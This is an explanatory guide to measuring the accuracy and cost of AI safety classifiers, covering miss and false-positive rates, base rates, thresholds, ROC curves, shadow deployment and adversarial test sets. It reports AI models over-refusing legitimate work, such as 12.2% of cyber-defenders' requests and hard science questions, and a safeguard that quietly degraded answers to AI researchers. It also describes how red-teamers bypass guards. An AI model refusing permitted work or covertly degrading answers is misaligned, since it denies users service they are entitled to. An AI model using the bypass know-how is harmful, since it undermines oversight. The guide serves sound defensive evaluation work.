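# How to evaluate the accuracy and overhead of AI safety classifiers

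## What does a safety classifier do, and which numbers describe its errors and its cost?

A safety classifier is a model that scores requests, answers or actions for harm while an AI system is running. Companies use these classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text in small pieces called tokens. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model answers anyway. With a classifier in place, a jailbreak has to get past the classifier too. The classifier is part of a safety layer, which checks requests, answers and actions at run time and can block them. The layer consists of classifiers, fixed rules written in code, and the software that acts on their results.

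Developers usually describe a safety layer with a few percentages, and two that look alike can be fractions of very different things. A 5% miss rate means that the layer lets through five of every hundred harmful items, while a 5% false-positive rate means that it wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, or five million a day on a service that receives a hundred million of them daily.

### The path of one request

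When a user sends a question to a guarded model, an input classifier scores it before the model starts to answer. If the score is above a set threshold, the software blocks the request and shows a stock refusal. Otherwise the model starts to answer, and an output classifier checks the answer as it streams to the user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that produces a new score after every token. Each score estimates, from the text so far, whether the whole answer will be harmful. When a score crosses the threshold, the software stops the stream, but it cannot take back what the user has already read.

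That last step can fail even when the classifier is right. During testing, one attack report on this system seemed to show a complete bypass. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. An evaluation that only runs stored texts through the classifier and counts the verdicts would have missed this fault, which is a good reason to test the whole safety layer as users encounter it.

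A request that a classifier flags can still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes what happens to flagged requests in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. An older, less capable model may answer a request that triggers the cybersecurity classifier, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked outright. Anthropic also describes a milder response, adding instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer away from harm. An evaluator has to decide in advance which of these outcomes count as blocks. A harmless request that goes to the weaker model is best counted as a false alarm, since the user did not get the service they asked for. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) treats such fallbacks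 the same way.

### Types of classifier

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews defences against jailbreaks and sorts them by when they act (before, during or after generation) and by mechanism, from simple rules to full language models. A classifier's errors depend heavily on how much of the conversation it can see.

An input classifier sees only the request, an output classifier sees only the answer, and an exchange classifier reads both together. Reading both helps because an answer can look harmless until it is read with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an exchange classifier with an older pair of input and output classifiers by paying people to attack them, a practice known as red-teaming. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous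 target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, but two vulnerabilities are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and the two systems were guarding different Claude models. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models that read text and return a label. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known examples that anyone can run alongside any chatbot. A linear probe instead uses activations, the internal numbers that the guarded model computes as it writes. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harm score. Only someone who can read the model's activations can run a probe, but it needs far less computation than a separate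 classifier because it reuses work the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 values each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, their probe almost matched a separate classifier derived from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

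Coded rules involve no learning. For example, Anthropic compares a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image with databases of known child abuse images. This kind of rule is very reliable for items on the list but can't detect new ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of one safety layer. The first, from January 2025, paired an input classifier with a streaming output classifier. It is named after its "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, from which a language model generates the training examples. Sharma and colleagues report separate figures for more than one version. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a jailbreak that worked across all the target questions, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later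 version, aimed at chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training, compared with 14% with no classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues describe the second generation, from January 2026, in which a probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where the probe and a separate exchange classifier score the exchange jointly. In a month's trial on live traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

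### Delay and computation

A safety layer can make users wait and can use up computing capacity, which are separate kinds of overhead. Wang and colleagues measure the delay as the average response time with the layer minus the average without it, and they record the additional graphics-processor memory separately. An input check that must finish before the model starts adds its whole running time to the wait. The same check running alongside the model uses just as much computation but may add no noticeable delay.

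*RealGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model designed for speed, reports both the time guards take per decision and the number of tokens they write. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, takes 29 milliseconds per decision and writes about 3 tokens, while a guard from the games company Roblox takes 244 milliseconds and writes about 54. Since a model writes its tokens one after another, a guard that writes an explanation before its verdict will generally be slow, however much hardware is available.

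All the overhead figures given above for Constitutional Classifiers measure computation, not delay, and their baselines differ. The 23.7% is relative to running the guarded model alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that the successor uses 3.5% as much computation as a classifier layer of the 2025 type. That is a nearly thirtyfold reduction, not the roughly sevenfold one that comparing 3.5 with 23.7 would suggest. Anthropic's announcement of the successor gives a third figure of roughly 1%, relative to serving the model Claude Opus 4.

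### Error rates

A safety classifier can flag a harmful item (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative, or miss), and it can flag a harmless item (a false positive, or false alarm) or pass it (a true negative). The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful items tested, and recall is one minus that rate. The false-positive rate is the number of harmless items flagged divided by the number of harmless items tested. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) defines the miss rate as Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 1) and the benign pass rate, which is one minus the false-positive rate, as Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 0), where f(x) = 0 means that the classifier passes item x, and y is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it is harmless.

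The bar in these formulas means "given that". Both rates are fractions of items whose true label is already fixed, so neither changes merely because harmful items become rarer or more common. They do change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more harm and blocks more harmless work, and a developer can therefore make either rate look excellent by letting the other one go. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested several guard models on identical items:

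| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose language models (mean) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

ShieldGemma has the best result in the first column, but it missed half of the harmful items. WildGuard did better than Aegis on both measures. The choice between WildGuard and Llama Guard depends on how many extra false alarms are acceptable to prevent one miss.

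Both rates also depend on how "harmful" is defined. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a safety margin of questions that were very probably harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Most blocks in the old margin were false positives if judged by actual danger, but correct under the policy at the time. A developer can therefore lower the false-positive rate by making the classifier more accurate or by changing the policy, and Anthropic did both.

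Published recall figures also depend on what the denominator counts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which Claude rates each conversation for harm right after answering. On Fable 5, these ratings flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% therefore measures agreement with the stronger classifier and leaves out any harm that classifier misses. The method marks conversations for review and leaves blocking to other safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*.

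The guarded model may refuse a request that its classifier has missed. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that also get a harmful answer. The 95% figure for Constitutional Classifiers covers the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so it doesn't mean that the classifier alone misses 5% of attacks.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, treats a high F1 as a reliable sign that a guard blocks unsafe content and lets safe content pass. That is reasonable for comparing guards on one test set, but not for predicting how a guard will perform on live traffic, because precision depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that is harmful.

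### Why the base rate matters

Harmful traffic can be very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. These messages come from people in distress rather than attackers, but rarity affects detection in the same way. OpenAI compares detecting such messages to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

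Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%, and the safety layer has a miss rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Both error rates would be strong results.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The layer flags about 595 exchanges and 95 of them are harmful, so precision is about 16%. Five out of six alarms are false. The general formula is

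precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless exchanges for half the alarms to be genuine at this base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that go rogue, applies the same formula to a language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. The judge's precision is 60% on the benchmark's test set, where 8.1% of cases are rogue. *StepShield* calls that base rate realistic, and it may be for some agents. At a base rate of 0.01%, the same judge would raise about 590 alarms for every genuine one.

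In the example, the false-positive rate also differs from the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic flagged, rightly or wrongly, and is 0.06% here. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for live traffic is also a flag rate, although Anthropic's announcement presents it as a refusal rate on harmless queries. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the true false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%, and it could be well below that if many of the flagged queries were real attacks. The 0.05% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier missed.

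The layer in the example has an F1 of 0.27. With the same two error rates, it would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least useful of these measures, and alone it is almost worthless as evidence about a safety classifier. The layer makes about 505 errors in a million verdicts, so it is 99.95% accurate. A classifier that never flags anything makes only 100 errors and is 99.99% accurate, although it misses every harmful exchange. If the layer missed 50 harmful exchanges instead of 5, its accuracy would drop by less than 0.005 percentage points.

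Developers still publish accuracy figures. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear-weapons questions on hundreds of synthetic cases and reported 96.2% accuracy, a 94.8% detection rate and no false positives. The detection rate is more informative than the accuracy, which depends on the share of harmful cases in the test. If every case was either harmful or harmless, the three figures imply that about 73% were harmful, a far higher share than any ordinary service would see. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 27% accurate on that test and 99.99% accurate on the traffic in the example.

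## At what threshold, and on what harmless traffic, should errors be measured?

A miss rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier can miss fewer harmful items simply by flagging more of everything. A pattern-matching guard in *StepShield* caught 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Flagging 78% of all cases at random would have caught about 78% of the rogue ones, so the guard's patterns added only about eight percentage points. About 9% of its alerts were correct, on a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue.

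Changing the threshold can greatly change the miss rate. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), a comparison of detectors for malicious prompts, gives results for one detector at its default threshold of 0.9 and at a recalculated one. With the recalculated threshold, recall rose from 0.638 to 0.868, so the miss rate fell from 36% to 13%, while the false-positive rate rose only slightly.

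An evaluator should measure errors at the threshold the service will use, and should choose that threshold using items that are not in the test. A threshold chosen to fit the test items will usually do worse on new ones, especially if the evaluator lowered it until the classifier missed nothing in the test.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a classifier's results at every threshold. Suppose five harmful items get scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Lowering the threshold in steps gives these results:

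| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal between those corners, and a good classifier's curve rises steeply at the left. A service's operating point is the point on the curve where it chooses to run.

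The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the harmful item scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88.

AUC can be very misleading about low false-positive rates. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes a set of open-source guard tools, reports both AUC and recall for detectors of attacks hidden in prompts. These are its results on English text:

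| Detector | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.980 | 97.5% |
| PromptGuard 2, faster version | 0.995 | 88.7% |

PromptGuard 2 has the lowest AUC and by far the lowest miss rate. PromptGuard 1 has a slightly higher AUC but misses almost four-fifths of attacks at the same false-positive rate. This can happen because false-positive rates between 0 and 1% cover only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they add at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. A busy service has to operate in or near that range, but a classifier could catch no attacks at false-positive rates below 1% and still have an AUC of 0.99.

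### Choosing a measure

AUC is useful early in development, when a team is comparing training methods and hasn't set a threshold. F1 is better for comparing finished products whose thresholds the buyer can't change, as long as the test set has roughly the same mix of harmful and harmless items as the buyer's traffic. F1 also gives misses and false alarms a fixed relative weight, which may not match the buyer's priorities.

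*Llama Guard* (2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, reports an F1 of 0.872 for Llama Guard and 0.816 for GPT-4, but the better choice depends on how misses are weighed against false alarms. For every 100 harmful items, the published precision and recall imply that Llama Guard missed about 14 and raised 12 false alarms, while GPT-4 missed about 5 and raised 37. GPT-4 is the better choice for anyone willing to accept about three extra false alarms to prevent one miss. On live traffic, where harmless items are much more common, preventing each miss would mean many more false alarms.

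That comparison also used a threshold of 0.5 for every system that produced scores, although 0.5 may be strict for one classifier and lenient for another. At that threshold, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 0.874 and a recall of only 0.250. A lower threshold might have suited it better, so the low recall is weak evidence that the classifier itself was poor.

The most useful figure for a deployment decision is recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The evaluator first decides what share of harmless items the service can wrongly refuse. If the limit is 0.1%, they score a large set of harmless items and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. They then run the harmful items at that threshold and count the misses. Two classifiers compared this way wrongly refuse the same share of harmless items, so the one with fewer misses is better for that service.

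Both papers on Constitutional Classifiers set thresholds by limiting how often the classifiers flagged harmless traffic. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on conversations with several turns, and the total false-positive rate on single questions could be at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the classifiers could add at most 5 points. Cunningham and colleagues used a stricter and simpler rule for their main comparisons, setting thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

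For AI agents, the limit can be on lost work instead. *LlamaFirewall* compares how often attacks succeed against an agent when each detector's false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. An agent may be checked many times in a single task, so even a low false-positive rate per check can affect many tasks. With a 0.1% false-positive rate and 100 independent checks, almost one harmless task in ten would trigger at least one false alarm.

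### Ordinary traffic

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items are tested. Ordinary traffic, a random sample of what users send, shows how often a typical user will be wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues measured their 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai, so the rise was 19 conversations. Measuring the increase makes sense because Claude already refused some conversations without a classifier.

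A count of only 19 makes the rate imprecise. If each conversation is an independent trial, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The figure also applies only to classifiers for chemical weapons. A related version with broader rules, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

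Measuring much lower error rates requires much larger samples. Suppose a developer claims a false-positive rate of 0.05% and tests 1,000 harmless items. If the claim is true, the expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, and the probability of seeing none is 61%. But a classifier with twice the claimed rate would also produce no errors 37% of the time, and one with four times the rate, 14% of the time. Finding no errors in 1,000 items therefore can't verify the claim.

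*Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences that stop a model from revealing a password, reports that one defended model wrongly blocked 0.0% of ordinary prompts, with a 95% confidence interval running up to 0.37%. A test on about 1,000 prompts would give an interval of that width. To estimate a true error rate of 0.05% to within about 20%, an evaluator needs around 100 errors, which requires about 200,000 harmless items.

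### Harmless items that look harmful

Most ordinary traffic is far from a classifier's decision boundary. A student asking for help with an essay will rarely set off a chemical-weapons classifier, so testing on thousands of such requests gives little information about how it handles harmless questions from chemists. Over-blocking tests therefore use harmless items that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, an early and widely used set, contains questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stopping a program. OR-Bench and PHTest are larger sets built on the same idea.

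False-positive rates can be much higher on harmless science questions than on ordinary traffic. The chemical-weapons classifiers that raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally did better on these questions at the same level of robustness. They conclude that the high rate is mainly due to the classifier's poor understanding of science. That is plausible, but a working chemist would still have faced the false positives.

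Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, tested 22 guard configurations on both look-alike prompts and attacks. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards. Their tables give only F1 scores, but if every prompt in a set is harmless, an F1 of F means that the guard let through F / (2 − F) of the prompts.

Microsoft's Azure guard scored 1.000 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. But it scored only 0.010 on SAGE, a set of harmful prompts, and 0.162 on the jailbreak set WildJailbreak. A guard that never flagged anything would also get a perfect score on PHTest, so a good score there doesn't show that a guard works unless it is also tested on attacks.

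Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Kumar and colleagues also used as a guard, moved in the opposite direction. When they asked it to reason step by step before each verdict, its score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.778 to 0.895. Its score on PHTest fell from 0.963 to 0.821, which means it went from blocking about 7% of the harmless prompts to about 30%.

Results also vary between collections of harmless prompts. Amazon's Bedrock guard scored 0.950 on Arena, a set of general user requests, and 0.112 on Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection made up mostly of role-play instructions. If all of the role-play collection's prompts are harmless, the guard blocked about 94% of them, a problem that a developer who tested only on Arena would miss.

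Moving a single classifier's threshold raises or lowers recall and false positives together along its ROC curve. This fits Kumar and colleagues' argument that every gain in safety reduces usability. However, a different classifier can have a better curve, with higher recall and fewer false positives. In the paper's tables, GPT-4o scored higher than OpenAI's moderation service on both look-alike sets and all five attack sets, but it took about a second per attack prompt, compared with 0.28 seconds for the moderation service.

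Specialist users can supply real examples of harmless requests that look harmful, so test designers don't have to invent them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from defenders in a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. The study tested the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier, but the same kind of data would work well for testing one.

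| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The average understates the problem in some categories, since the models refused almost half of the requests in one important category and none in another. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Removing those statements from the same tasks reduced the rate to 13.7%. An over-blocking test should therefore include the explanations honest specialists tend to give.

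Campbell and colleagues also emphasise vocabulary. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. However, those percentages imply that only about 5% of requests contained such words and nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Replacing a few alarming words in a test set would therefore miss most of the refusals.

The 12.2% also depends on what counts as a refusal. The paper includes vague answers and polite deflections. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says the rate rises further when degraded answers are included. These descriptions conflict, and the original paper's explicit definition is the safer one to follow.

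### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic but doesn't affect what users see. This gives a developer far more data than a test set could, and the data comes from the service's real users. Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 and found a flag rate of 0.05%, or about 500 flags per million queries.

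To get a false-positive rate from a flag rate, which includes correct flags, an evaluator can ask people to label the flagged items:

false-positive rate = flag rate × share of flags that are wrong / (1 − base rate).

When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the false-positive rate is approximately the flag rate multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. If reviewers judged 60% of the flags to be wrong, a flag rate of 0.05% would mean a false-positive rate of about 0.03%. This takes fairly little work because reviewers only need to read the flagged items, or a random sample of them. Cunningham and colleagues report the flag rate but not the share of flags that were wrong. Estimating misses is much harder because the missed items are somewhere in the 99.95% of traffic that the classifier passed.

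Their paper contrasts the 0.05% with the 0.38% of a year earlier, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. But the earlier measurement counted additional refusals in a sample of conversations, while the later one counted flagged queries over a month. The paper also gives a fairer comparison, with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design that had a production refusal rate of 0.073%. By that comparison, the reduction is closer to a third. Two intermediate systems had even lower rates, of 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more computation.

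The same comparison shows why a public data set can't fully replace live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and a single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the rebuilt design refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. Both rates were below the 0.1% target, but a service with more scientists or programmers could easily see rates above it.

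Users don't see refusals during shadow deployment, so it can't measure how they react to them. Once the classifier starts to block, some users will rephrase and try again, and some will leave, so a developer should measure the rate again after launch.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

An average trigger rate that sounds low can still mean many frustrated users, as Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and are stricter than would be ideal. Flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

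The complaints began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, although the same question soon got a normal answer. Researchers were angrier about another safeguard, which would worsen answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. Within days, Anthropic began telling those users when it moved them to the older model. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

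The secrecy was a serious problem for evaluators. Users can't report a false positive if they don't know that a safeguard has acted, and a test that checks only for refusals or visible switches would record the affected answer as a pass.

The 5% figure is a flag rate per session, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per query. If a session had 20 queries and flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 1% of sessions, while 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. Real flags tend to cluster, because someone who asks one biology question often asks another. Most users could therefore go for weeks without a switch while a biologist saw one in nearly every session. Users would have learned much more from separate rates for biology, coding and other kinds of work than from the average.

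False positives then rose for some users and fell for others. Anthropic suspended access to the model on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic says it verified that the retrained biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a miss rate or a false-positive rate. The 85% drop helps people with everyday health questions, but it doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one did.

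## What should an adversarial test set contain, and how are its items labelled?

An adversarial test set is a fixed collection of harmful items that people have written or altered to escape detection. Evaluators use it to measure a classifier's miss rate, but the result applies only to the kinds of harm and attack in the set. A classifier could miss every harmful request in Zulu and still have a low miss rate on an English test. The evaluator has to decide what the set should cover, and then how to judge each result.

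### From a written policy to test items

The first step is to write down what the classifier should block. Without a written policy, people labelling the same request will often disagree, and they will have no standard for deciding who is right.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a large benchmark, also known as GuardSet-X, based on more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law and social media. The team used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 specific rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. For each rule, they prompted language models with few safety restrictions to write items that break it, then generated harmless counterparts on the same topics that comply with it.

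Harmless counterparts to harmful prompts, like the look-alike prompts in XSTest, show whether a classifier detects the harm or only the topic. For example, an evaluator could pair a request for help trading on news of a secret merger with a question about how banks prevent such trading.

Llama Guard 2 shows why a test set needs harmless items. It had the highest recall of 19 guards on items from the legal domain, at 86.6%, so a test with only harmful items would have ranked it first. But its F1 was only 62.2%. If half of the items were harmless, it must have flagged about 92% of those too, and flagging everything would have given a higher F1, of 66.7%.

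Most of the benchmark's policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so it may leave out harms that matter more elsewhere. The rule violations in model-generated items may also differ from those people commit. Adding examples from real misuse reports helps with both problems.

### Coverage tables

A list of harm categories isn't enough, because a classifier that recognises a plain request for malware may miss the same request in another language or inside a role-play. The evaluator therefore crosses the harm categories with attack families, which are groups of attacks that use the same basic method. Languages, conversation lengths and surrounding material, such as uploaded documents, are further dimensions. Each combination is a cell in a coverage table, and the evaluator should set a minimum number of items per cell before collecting any. This invented example gives the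 misses and the number of items tested:

| | Direct request | Role-play | Translated | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 of 400 | 6 of 200 | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Malware | 3 of 400 | 5 of 200 | 30 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Weapons | 1 of 400 | 4 of 200 | 2 of 50 | none tested |

The overall miss rate is 64 in 2,050, or about 3%. But the classifier misses 60% of translated malware requests, and nobody has tested weapons requests in long conversations. An attacker who finds a weak cell can keep using it, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the risk. The overall rate also depends on which items the evaluator chooses. Doubling the number of direct requests would lower it to about 2.2% without any change in the classifier.

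The number of cells grows quickly. Ten harm categories, twelve attack families, five languages, three conversation lengths and two kinds of context give 3,600 combinations, or 180,000 items at 50 per cell. A practical compromise is to cover every combination of harm category and attack family, and to spread the other dimensions so that, for instance, every language occurs with every attack family. Very small cells are of little use, because a classifier that misses one item in ten still has about a 35% chance of missing none in a cell of ten.

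Recall in POLY-GUARD varied greatly between domains, as these results for three of the guards show:

| Domain | Granite Guardian 3B | WildGuard | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 81.6% | 85.1% | 54.8% |
| Regulation (EU AI Act) | 79.3% | 72.7% | 3.8% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 89.1% | 72.3% | 23.7% |
| Finance | 86.0% | 77.1% | 60.6% |
| Law | 74.3% | 63.8% | 65.8% |
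| Education | 84.4% | 65.2% | 23.1% |
| Code generation | 54.6% | 50.3% | 29.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 90.0% | 86.2% | 75.9% |

Llama Guard 4 caught three-quarters of the harmful cybersecurity items but under 4% of those based on the EU AI Act, likely because Meta's own list of harms covers little of what the Act restricts. If so, the low score reflects a difference in policy more than a failure of detection, but a company that has to comply with the Act would still need another guard.

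Results also vary within a domain. On Instagram's rules, the mean F1 across all guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. An average can rise while an important category gets worse. Llama Guard's average F1 on these rules rose from 0.294 in its first version to 0.605 in its fourth, but its hate-speech score peaked at 0.777 in the third version and fell to 0.734 in the fourth.

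Attacks can change the ranking of guards. Kang and colleagues took items that five leading guards had all flagged, added adversarial text, and counted how many each guard then let through. In cybersecurity, Granite Guardian 5B let through 91% of the altered items and WildGuard about 8%, although Granite Guardian 5B had slightly higher recall on the unaltered items. WildGuard's failure rate under attack ranged from about 4% in finance to 36% on items based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Testing harm categories and attack families separately would have missed these differences.

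Most guards did better on conversations than on single messages. In cybersecurity, 13 of the 14 guards compared had a higher F1 on conversations, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the extra context. However, the user's intent gradually becomes clear in these conversations, so the result may not hold for attackers who use many turns to hide their intent.

### Near-duplicates and withheld attacks

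A test set with thousands of items can contain very few different requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that read a model's activations, uses a public release of twelve attack families. In one family, all the prompts made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests, each with an added string, and also tested the requests without the strings. Comparing the two results shows how much a detector relies on the strings.

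Near-duplicates make results look more certain than they are. They can also inflate measured accuracy when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, since the classifier may recognise it. Searching for identical text won't find paraphrases or translations. A safer method is to group items by underlying request and keep each group entirely in the development data or entirely in the test set.

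Even without duplicates, items from one source share wording patterns that a classifier can learn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect using linear probes and 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, a probe trains on part of every dataset and is tested on the rest. Depending on the model, this gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than leaving one whole dataset out of training and testing on it.

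One reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the datasets. If most harmful prompts come from some datasets and most harmless ones from others, a probe can usually infer the label from the dataset. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and between 28% and 44% of the features that most influenced the probes' predictions were shortcuts of this kind.

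An evaluator should withhold whole attack families from development, including threshold selection. A classifier trained on hundreds of role-play attacks will learn to catch role-play, so testing it on another role-play prompt shows little about how it handles a new kind of attack.

In Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues based their figure of over 95% on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The test had two weaknesses. All the attempts targeted the same ten questions, so it covered many methods but few requests. The researchers also set their thresholds using the jailbreak dataset that included these attempts, so the attempts may have influenced the thresholds, though not the training.

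It also helps to put each kind of prompt in its own dataset and keep each detector's threshold fixed across them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this to test detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. It uses separate datasets for direct attacks, instructions hidden in documents, role-play jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Evaluators can then trace a drop in performance to a particular kind of prompt, which would be difficult with a single mixed set.

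### Why guards do worse on new prompts

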